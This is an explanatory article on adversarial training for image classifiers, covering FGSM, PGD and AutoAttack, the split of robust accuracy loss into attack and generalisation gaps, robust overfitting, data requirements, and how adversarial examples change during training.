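# Adversarial training and the mismatch between training-time and test-time adversarial examples

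## Adversarial training and where its examples differ from those at test time

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, resistant to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a model gets them wrong. While the model is still learning, a program makes such examples against it, and the model learns to give the correct answer on them. The examples an attacker makes against the finished model are different, because the attacker starts from other inputs and works against other weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The attacker may also search harder, change the input more, or change it in a way that training never covered. How much of the robustness gained in training carries over to these attacks depends on which of these differences are present and how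 large they are.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

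Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With illustrative figures of ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 150,000 pixel values, the output rises by 10.5, although each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

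### The objective: an inner search and an outer update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution of such pairs. The model's weights are θ. The loss L increases as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed perturbations. For images, 𝒮 usually contains every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most a fixed budget ε. A common choice of ε is 8 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, or 8/255 when they run from 0 to 1.

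The inner maximization is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, computes the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss. The attack on the next batch then targets the network with its updated weights. The training target is usually the label, but some methods use a clean anchor, an output computed on the unperturbed input that the output on the perturbed input must match.

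The weight update in this loop treats the worst perturbation as a constant, even though that perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. The gradient at the worst perturbation then still gives a direction in which the whole objective falls. Neural networks meet neither condition, because their functions have kinks and the inner search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the procedure because the adversarial loss kept falling in their training runs.

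If a model had a very small loss under the exact objective, almost no perturbation in 𝒮 could fool it. But training only approximates that objective. It replaces the expectation over 𝒟 with an average over a finite set of images, and the true maximum with a search of a few steps. A low training loss therefore shows only that this search no longer finds many perturbations that cause a high loss on these images.

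### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in search strength, that is, in how thoroughly they look for the worst perturbation within it. The cheapest in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

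$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With a budget of 8, FGSM changes a pixel value of 120 to 128 or 112, depending on the sign of the gradient. For a linear model such as logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. In a neural network, the gradient can change with the input, so a direction that increases the loss at x may not increase it eight units away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation.

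Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps bring the pixel at 120 to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. By then the other pixels have also moved, so the gradient for this one may point downward, in which case the next step takes it to 126. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several starts and keep the most damaging result. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

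Running PGD for more steps does not always improve its search for adversarial examples. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct label approaches 1. This can happen even if the network is not robust. Multiplying its raw class scores by a thousand, for example, leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow.

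*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks to address this and other ways a single search can fail. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of them increases the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, so that a common factor such as the thousand above cancels out, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes using only the network's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries for each image.

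AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Suppose that, of ten images, one attack breaks numbers 1 to 4 and another breaks numbers 3 to 6. Each alone leaves six images unbroken, but together they leave four. So the variety of the attacks matters even when none is much stronger than the rest.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation count as errors. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The same network can therefore have several robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255, one for each attack, and the lowest is the closest to its worst-case accuracy. For this reason, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports results for PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack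 side by side.

### Five differences

The examples of training can depart from those at test time in five ways, and each corresponds to a part of the min-max objective.

1. The data are new, because training draws a finite sample from 𝒟 and the attacker draws other inputs from it. A network that has practised on perturbed versions of one panda photograph must now deal with a perturbed version of a different one.
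2. The model is in another state, because θ changes with every update. In the tenth pass through the data, training makes its examples against the weights of that moment, while the attacker works against the weights at the end of the hundredth.
3. The search is stronger, because the attacker can come closer to the inner maximum than training could afford to at every update. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps and tested with up to twenty.
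4. The budget is another one, so that 𝒮 has a different size. A network trained at 8/255 may face an attacker who allows himself 16/255, and *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) accordingly writes the training budget and the test budget as two separate symbols.
5. The perturbation is of another kind, so that 𝒮 has a different shape. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, mention attackers who warp an image, recolour it, or overlay it with fog or snow, none of which has to stay within a small change at each pixel.

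An ordinary benchmark changes several of these at once. For example, running AutoAttack on the test set of a PGD-trained network may keep the training budget and kind of perturbation, but it uses new data and a stronger search. It also attacks only the final weights, whereas training attacked the weights at each earlier step. When robust accuracy is far lower than it was in training, the benchmark figure alone cannot show which change was responsible.

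### Splitting the gap

One further measurement separates the effect of the data from that of the attack: the training attack, run on the test data. Call the training attack A and the test attack B, and let E be the error, meaning 100% minus robust accuracy. For any finished model,

$$E_{\text{test}}(B)-E_{\text{train}}(A)=\underbrace{\big[E_{\text{test}}(B)-E_{\text{test}}(A)\big]}_{\text{attack gap}}+\underbrace{\big[E_{\text{test}}(A)-E_{\text{train}}(A)\big]}_{\text{robust generalisation gap}}$$

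The equation always holds because the test error under the training attack is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The attack gap is the difference in test error between the test-time attack and the training attack, while the robust generalisation gap is the difference in error between the test data and the training data under the training attack.

A hypothetical network has a robust accuracy of 90% on its training data and 55% on test data under PGD-10, and 50% on test data under AutoAttack, all at 8/255. Of the 40 points lost between training and test, 35 come from the change of data and 5 from the stronger attack.

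Dai and colleagues define the same kind of split, with a "source" set of perturbations in training and a "target" set at test time. Their terms use exact maxima, so they don't reflect differences in search strength. Replacing the maxima with measured errors includes search strength, but every term then depends on how well the attacks work. Their counterpart of the attack gap is never negative because their target set contains the source set, but a measured attack gap can be, for instance when the test budget is smaller than the training budget.

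Further measurements can divide the sum into more parts. If the network above fell from 50% to 30% when the AutoAttack budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, the attack gap would be 25 points, 5 from search and 20 from budget. The shares can depend on the order of the changes. If robust accuracy on the training data were 88% under AutoAttack, someone who changed the attack before the data would attribute 2 points to search and 38 to data, with the same total of 40. The shares are therefore meaningful only when the order of measurements is given.

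The sum does not account for changes in the model during training, since all three errors are the finished network's. Measuring the effect of those changes would mean keeping adversarial examples from earlier in training and comparing the finished network's error on them with its error on new examples made against its final weights. The robust generalisation gap includes a related effect. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) divides this gap, measured in expected loss, into the usual overfitting to a finite sample and a positive term called adversary shift, which arises because the perturbations come from an attack on a different model.

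The sum also doesn't measure how well training itself went. A network with 40% robust accuracy on training data, on test data and under AutoAttack has no gap but is still a poor defence. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) treats this shortfall separately, as the robust optimisation gap.

Either term can be close to zero while the other makes up nearly all of the loss. The table shows the worked example alongside two extreme cases, again with illustrative figures.

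| Network | Training data, training attack | Test data, training attack | Test data, AutoAttack | Robust generalisation gap | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, trained on PGD-10 | 90% | 55% | 50% | 35 points | 5 points |
| Trained on FGSM, beats only FGSM | 85% | 84% | 0% | 1 point | 84 points |
| Trained on PGD-10, memorised its data | 98% | 3% | 2% | 95 points | 1 point |

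In a network that has learned to resist only FGSM, a single gradient step leads to harmless points, but harmful ones remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget. FGSM fails on new photographs just as it does on the training photographs, so training and test errors under FGSM are both low and the robust generalisation gap is close to zero. Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the robustness had carried over almost perfectly. A multi-step attack finds the harmful points and reduces accuracy to zero. When this collapse happens suddenly during single-step training, it is called catastrophic overfitting.

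The network that memorised its data was trained with a strong attack. PGD-10 succeeds on nearly every image that AutoAttack can break, so switching to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by one point, and someone who checked only for a weak attack would find nothing wrong. But the network has learned the correct answer only near each training image, so it is not robust elsewhere. Robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy gradually falls on test data while still rising on training data, causes the same problem, though seldom as severely.

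## The same attack on new data

Even when the attack and the budget stay the same, robust accuracy can be only half as high on new images as on the training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD to train a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was close to perfect on the training images but only 47% on the test images, although its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave a robust test accuracy of around 90% and a much smaller gap between training and test images.

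The robust generalisation gap describes a network at one moment, so it doesn't show whether training went on for too long. Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy over the course of training. A network whose robust test accuracy has levelled off at 50% may have a large gap without robust overfitting. Ordinary training can also produce a network that classifies every training image correctly but gets some test images wrong, yet its test accuracy usually holds steady or improves as training continues.

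### The fall in the course of training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this fall by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracking robust test accuracy throughout training. They used a PGD-10 attack with a budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling.

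The same thing happened on three other image collections. The accuracies below are 100% minus the errors Rice and colleagues reported, and the final figures are averages over the last five passes.

| Data | Budget | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
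| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than on the change to each pixel, the drops ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 points on ImageNet.

Because the decline on CIFAR-10 began soon after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lowered the rate more gradually. The curves became smoother, but robust test accuracy still fell, and its peak was lower than with the sudden drop. Wider networks reached a higher peak but also lost accuracy afterwards.

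The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on images outside the training set was highest. Early stopping also largely explains the apparent advantage over plain PGD training of TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. Many researchers regarded TRADES as a substantial advance, but its published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack, reached 57.7% at its best point.

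Using the test set to choose when to stop training inflates the measured accuracy. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when the test set determined the stopping point. Other common treatments for overfitting, used without early stopping, did worse. Penalties on large weights gave a final robust accuracy of 47.0% or less, depending on the penalty. Masking a random square of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%.

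*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* offers a possible explanation for why stopping early helps. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, it derives an upper limit on the gap, measured in expected loss. One term of this limit is proportional to the budget, the step size and the number of updates, and it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. In ordinary training the budget is zero, so the term disappears. In adversarial training, more updates or a larger budget raise the limit even when data are plentiful. This explanation is unproven, because the losses of neural networks aren't convex and an upper limit can rise without the gap rising. Other explanations start from the adversary, which changes whenever the weights do.

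### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a shortage of data can cause a large gap whatever the training method. Their example has two classes of points with d coordinates each. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a point of class y is

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}$$

where μ is an unknown vector of length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. In high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, and a classifier has to combine many coordinates.

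Some illustrative figures show how the argument works. Let d be 10,000, σ be 5, and every coordinate of μ be +1 or −1.

1. **Learning from one example.** The learner sees a single labelled point and uses w = yx as its weights. It classifies a new point by the sign of the sum of products between w and that point. For a new point of the positive class, this sum is 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The sum is almost never negative, so one example is enough for high clean accuracy.
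2. **Attacking the result.** The attacker shifts every coordinate of the new point by ε against the sign of the corresponding weight. This lowers the sum by ε times the total absolute size of the weights. The weights contain all the noise of the single training example, so their average absolute size is about 4. A shift of 0.25 lowers the sum by about 10,000, which cancels the average signal, and the learner now misclassifies about half of the new points.
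3. **Averaging more examples.** With 100 examples, the learner averages the products yx. The noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5, and the average absolute size of a weight falls to about 1. The same attack now lowers the sum by only about 2,500. That leaves 7,500, with a standard deviation of about 560, so the attack almost never succeeds.

More generally, the number n of examples that a learner needs for a small robust error lies between two limits:

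$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here c and C are constants, d is the number of coordinates, and the budget is at least on the order of d^(−1/4). For smaller budgets, a single example is enough for robustness too. With a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of d, while clean accuracy still takes only one.

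The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including ones that don't use a linear classifier. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues drew μ at random. Given the training examples, new positive points then form a bell-shaped cloud around some centre z, and new negative points form an identical cloud around −z. If the examples are few and noisy, they give little information about μ, and every coordinate of z is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract z from each positive point and add it to each negative point, which centres both clouds on zero. The clouds are now identical, so any classifier gets half of the points wrong on average. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because z depends only on the training examples.

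Not all data have this property. Schmidt and colleagues also studied points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, with each coordinate only slightly more likely to match its class than not. A learner can replace every perturbed coordinate with its sign, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy as well. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the step made no significant difference.

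Schmidt and colleagues tested how much data robustness requires on real images by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments support the idea that part of the gap comes from too little data. They don't explain why robust accuracy fell during the training runs of Rice and colleagues, since the number of images stayed the same throughout.

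### Memorising the training images

Li and Li (2023) asked why a network that is robust only around its training images can still be accurate on new, unperturbed ones. Their paper, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses "robust overfitting" to mean the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, whether or not robust test accuracy fell during training.

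Their setting has two classes and N training points with D coordinates each. Points of opposite classes lie more than twice the budget apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Li and Li also assume that a network of moderate size classifies clean data almost perfectly but often fails under attack. From this network, f, they construct another classifier, g:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within the budget of training point } x_i\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

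An attacker who starts from a training point can't leave the region in which g gives the correct label, so g is perfectly robust on the training data. g also labels almost all new clean points correctly, using either f or the label of a nearby training point. But on new points far from the training data, g is exactly as vulnerable as f.

This kind of memorising takes roughly N × D extra parameters, because the network has to compute the distance from its input to each of the N training points, and each distance takes about D parameters. But Li and Li proved that, for some data distributions satisfying the same assumptions, a small robust test error requires a number of parameters exponential in D. A network may therefore be large enough to memorise its training data robustly but far too small to be robust on new data.

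The exponential figure is a worst case and may not apply to photographs. The construction also shows that a memorising network exists, but not that training would find it. Li and Li addressed the second point with a two-layer convolutional network and artificial inputs made of patches. One patch contains the signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch, with a budget slightly smaller than the strength of the signal.

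In this setting, Li and Li proved that training passes through three stages. The network first learns the signal and can soon classify clean inputs. Its progress on the signal then almost stops, because the attack removes nearly all of the signal from the perturbed inputs. Finally, the network reduces the still-high loss on those inputs by memorising the noise in each training example, which the attack leaves unchanged. The trained network can use the signal to classify new clean inputs. Under attack, the signal is almost gone, and the memorised noise doesn't help because a new input has different noise.

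Li and Li also simulated this process with 20 training examples. Robust accuracy reached 100% on the training data but only 17.5% on the test data, while clean test accuracy was 98.5%. However, they set the budget equal to the strength of the signal, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust accuracy on new data, so perfect robust accuracy on the training data guaranteed a gap of at least 50 points.

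Li and Li's experiments with real images are less direct. On CIFAR-10, making a residual network ten times wider raised robust accuracy on the training data from 64% to nearly 100%. They report that the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data stayed large at first as networks grew, then gradually narrowed in the largest ones. This is consistent with smaller networks having enough capacity to memorise the training data but not to become robust, though larger networks could generalise better for other reasons.

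Noise in the labels can also force a gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the gap to the law of robustness, a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. It states that fitting noisy data with a smooth function, one whose output changes only gradually with its input, takes many more parameters than merely fitting the data. Suppose that the random part of the labels has variance s². No predictor can have an expected squared error below s² on new data, but on the training data it can, by fitting the noise. Let R be its average squared error on the clean training data, and let K be the fastest rate at which its output changes with the input. An attack with budget ε can then move the output by at most K × ε, which gives

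$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; s^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+K\varepsilon\big)^2$$

For example, if s² is 0.04, R is 0.01 and K × ε is 0.05, the gap in squared error is at least 0.0175. For a given function, this lower bound is largest when the budget is zero. So the inequality shows that ordinary overfitting to noise also produces a robust gap when the function is smooth enough. It does not explain why networks on CIFAR-10 generalise so much worse under attack than on clean images.

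### New images or a different kind of image

A second possible cause of a drop in robust accuracy from training to test is that the test images are of a different kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, separated the two causes in an experiment with altered images. They argued that networks are vulnerable partly because they rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They used an adversarially trained network to remove such patterns from CIFAR-10.

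For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image or random noise. They adjusted it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original, then gave it the original's label. The new images therefore contained mainly the patterns that the robust network used. The researchers trained a fresh network on these images without any attacks, then measured its robust accuracy on three sets of images, each time allowing perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25.

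| Images under attack | Robust accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 77.33% | – |
| Altered test images | 62.49% | −14.84 points |
| Ordinary test images | 48.27% | −14.22 points |

The altered test images went through the same process as the altered training images, so the first drop of almost 15 points is a generalisation gap. The second drop of about 14 points comes from the difference between altered and ordinary images. Without the middle row, a reader could attribute the whole 29-point loss to overfitting.

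This even split is specific to the experiment, in which the network itself was not adversarially trained and its training images differed from ordinary photographs by design. In a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, the training and test images come from the same collection, so nearly all of the drop under a fixed attack should be a generalisation gap. Differences between the kinds of images used for training and testing can matter again when training uses images from another source, including computer-generated ones.

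### Perturbed weights and extra images

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, is an attempt to reduce the gap without new data. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in 2020, and *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* lists their work among the remedies for robust overfitting. As Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, the method searches for harmful perturbations of the network's weights. The objective then has a second maximum:

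$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here v is a change to the weights θ, limited to a small fraction of their size. For each batch, the program makes adversarial examples as usual, then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss on these examples. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights.

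A network can do well on this objective only if its answers stay accurate when its weights change slightly. If it has memorised a training image through a precise combination of weights, a small change may undo this, so AWP should favour solutions that depend less on individual images. AWP also makes the training data harder to fit, so the gap can shrink simply because robust accuracy on the training data is lower, which is no benefit unless robust test accuracy also rises. The same is true of any remedy that restricts how closely a network can fit its data.

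Extra data address the shortage that Schmidt and colleagues identified. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier. The best robust test accuracy rose to 59.8%, compared with 53.3% for plain PGD training with the same type of network. None of the other remedies they tried improved significantly on early stopping. With the extra data, robust accuracy averaged 52.9% at the end of training, but it varied widely from one pass to the next instead of declining steadily. Early stopping was therefore still useful, mainly to avoid the bad passes.

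More recent work uses generative models to produce many more training images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranked a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) first on CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. The network trained with 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every image in the original training set. Its accuracy is 93.68% on clean test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. RobustBench lists 59.53% at the same budget for a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images.

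This 14-point improvement can't all be attributed to the synthetic images, because the newer network is also much larger. The figures don't show how far the robust generalisation gap has narrowed, since they don't include robust accuracy on the training data. AutoAttack may be stronger than the attack used in training, in which case part of the remaining loss is an attack gap.

Even the figures on the RobustBench leaderboard are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. The leaderboard accepts results from outside researchers who design attacks for a particular defence. One CIFAR-10 entry, which adds the MeanSparse operation to the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but ranks second because a different attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry used 50 million synthetic images and has an accuracy of 75.22%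 on clean images but only 42.67% under AutoAttack.

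## Adversarial examples change as training proceeds

Adversarial training that makes 200 passes through the data perturbs each photograph 200 times. Nearly all of these perturbations target versions of the weights that later updates replace before the test attack begins.

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, define the distribution that these examples follow at each step. Let θ_t be the weights after t updates, and let a_t(x, y) be the adversarial example that PGD makes from image x with label y against those weights. If the image and its label come from the data distribution 𝒟, then the pair (a_t(x, y), y) follows the induced distribution 𝒟_t. With m training images and a learning rate η, the next update is

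$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta_t,\,a_t(x_i,y_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is one step of ordinary training on examples from 𝒟_t. But the new weights change the perturbations, which produces a new distribution 𝒟_{t+1}. Ordinary training has no such feedback, because its images stay the same.

### Old examples and the finished network

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a ResNet-50 and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. They then attacked the test images using each network's weights from earlier epochs and tested the finished network on the resulting images.

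The fully trained ResNet-50 classified adversarial examples from the first training epochs almost as well as unperturbed images. Its accuracy on later examples fell at the points in training where the learning rate had been reduced. The wide network behaved similarly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the weights changing little after the first reduction. An attack on the weights from that stage then finds much the same weak points as an attack on the final weights.

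Adversarial examples can also be weaker when they are made using a different network at the same stage of training. One wide network had a robust accuracy of 49.7% when attacked directly, but 65.7% on examples made by attacking a copy trained independently with the same method.

An adversarial example from early in training may have helped shape the network's weights even if it no longer fools the finished network, so Gupta and colleagues tried leaving these early examples out. In their delayed adversarial training, a network trains on unperturbed images until its training loss levels off, and then on PGD-10 examples. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10.

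| Network | Adversarial throughout, full run | Delayed, full run | Adversarial throughout, stopped early | Delayed, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 48.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 41.1% |

Skipping adversarial examples early in training reduced robustness little or not at all. For ResNet-50, it shortened the full run from 6.8 hours to 3.7, and robust accuracy under a 100-step attack was 39.9%, compared with 39.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The largest loss in the table is 0.7 points, for the ResNet-50 trained with early stopping. But switching to adversarial examples after the learning rate had dropped reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues explain that the network could then no longer adapt to them.

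Delayed training may help simply because it leaves less time for robust overfitting. The results for ResNet-18 fit this explanation. With adversarial training throughout, robust accuracy was 3.6 points lower after the full run than after early stopping, but with delayed training it was only 0.7 points lower. The wide network showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 0.7 points for adversarial training throughout and 3.9 points for delayed training.

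### A fixed snapshot or the current model

Training could also generate all its adversarial examples against one fixed snapshot of the model, so that they do not adapt as the weights change. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, compared this with attacks on the current model. Unlike a deep network, Fuzzy ARTMAP stores labelled boxes in the input space and gives a new input the label of the box that wins a competition among them. It receives each training image once, in a stream, and learns by enlarging a box or adding a new one.

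If f₀ is a snapshot trained on clean images and f_{t−1} is the model just before update t, the two ways of making an example are

$$x_{\text{fixed}}=A(f_0,x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{current}}=A(f_{t-1},x,y)$$

where A is the attack. Each method also had a selective version, which trained only on adversarial examples that the model misclassified. Cairns and colleagues then attacked the final model directly. The table shows average robust accuracy over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, for pixel values between 0 and 1. They measured it on 1,000 test images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

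| Data | No adversarial training | Fixed snapshot | Current model | Fixed snapshot, selective | Current model, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (digits) | 21.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 61.5% | 14.8% | 51.2% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 24.4% | 14.9% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 34.8% |
| EMNIST (letters) | 37.1% | 13.0% | 26.9% | 27.2% | 25.8% |

On all four collections, training on every example from the fixed snapshot was worse than no adversarial training. Cairns and colleagues blame the outdated examples, because the model's decision boundary had moved after the attack on the snapshot. However, the selective versions did about equally well with either kind of example, so outdated examples weren't always harmful. The training order also differed, as the model saw all the clean images before the adversarial ones with the fixed snapshot, while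 the other method alternated between them.

On MNIST and EMNIST, attacking the current model did worse on its own than no adversarial training. Only one method improved on no adversarial training for all four datasets. It combined attacks on the current model with selective updates and a budget that rose in two stages, and it averaged 64.5% on MNIST and 39.8% on EMNIST.

Outdated attacks can also mislead a tester. On USPS, Cairns and colleagues also tested models with adversarial examples made against a separate convolutional network. The model trained on the fixed snapshot scored 63.8% on these examples, compared with 48.4% without adversarial training. A tester who used only these transferred examples would have ranked that model above all the others, even though it was the weakest defence.

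### Adversary shift

A network can face a different adversary at test time even if nobody reuses old examples. Bennouna and colleagues describe this effect by comparing two trained networks. Let D₁ and D₂ be independent data samples, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the networks adversarially trained on them, respectively. D₂[θ₁] denotes the second sample after a worst-case attack against θ₁, and ℓ(θ; D) denotes the average loss of network θ on data D.

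The expected gap for the first network is its loss on new data under attack minus its loss on its own training data under attack:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_1;D_2[\theta_1])-\ell(\theta_1;D_1[\theta_1])\big]$$

Adding and subtracting its loss on D₂[θ₂], the second sample attacked against the second network, splits the gap in two:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_1;D_2[\theta_1])-\ell(\theta_1;D_2[\theta_2])\big]}_{\text{adversary shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_1;D_2[\theta_2])-\ell(\theta_1;D_1[\theta_1])\big]}_{\text{data term}}$$

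In the adversary shift, the images stay the same and only the target of the attack changes. This term can't be negative, because D₂[θ₁] contains the worst perturbations for the first network. In the data term, each sample is perturbed against the network trained on it, so the difference comes from drawing a new sample.

Suppose that the first network's loss is 0.5 on its own attacked training data, 0.9 on the second sample attacked against the second network, and 1.4 on the second sample attacked against the first network. The gap of 0.9 between the first and last losses then consists of a data term of 0.4 and an adversary shift of 0.5.

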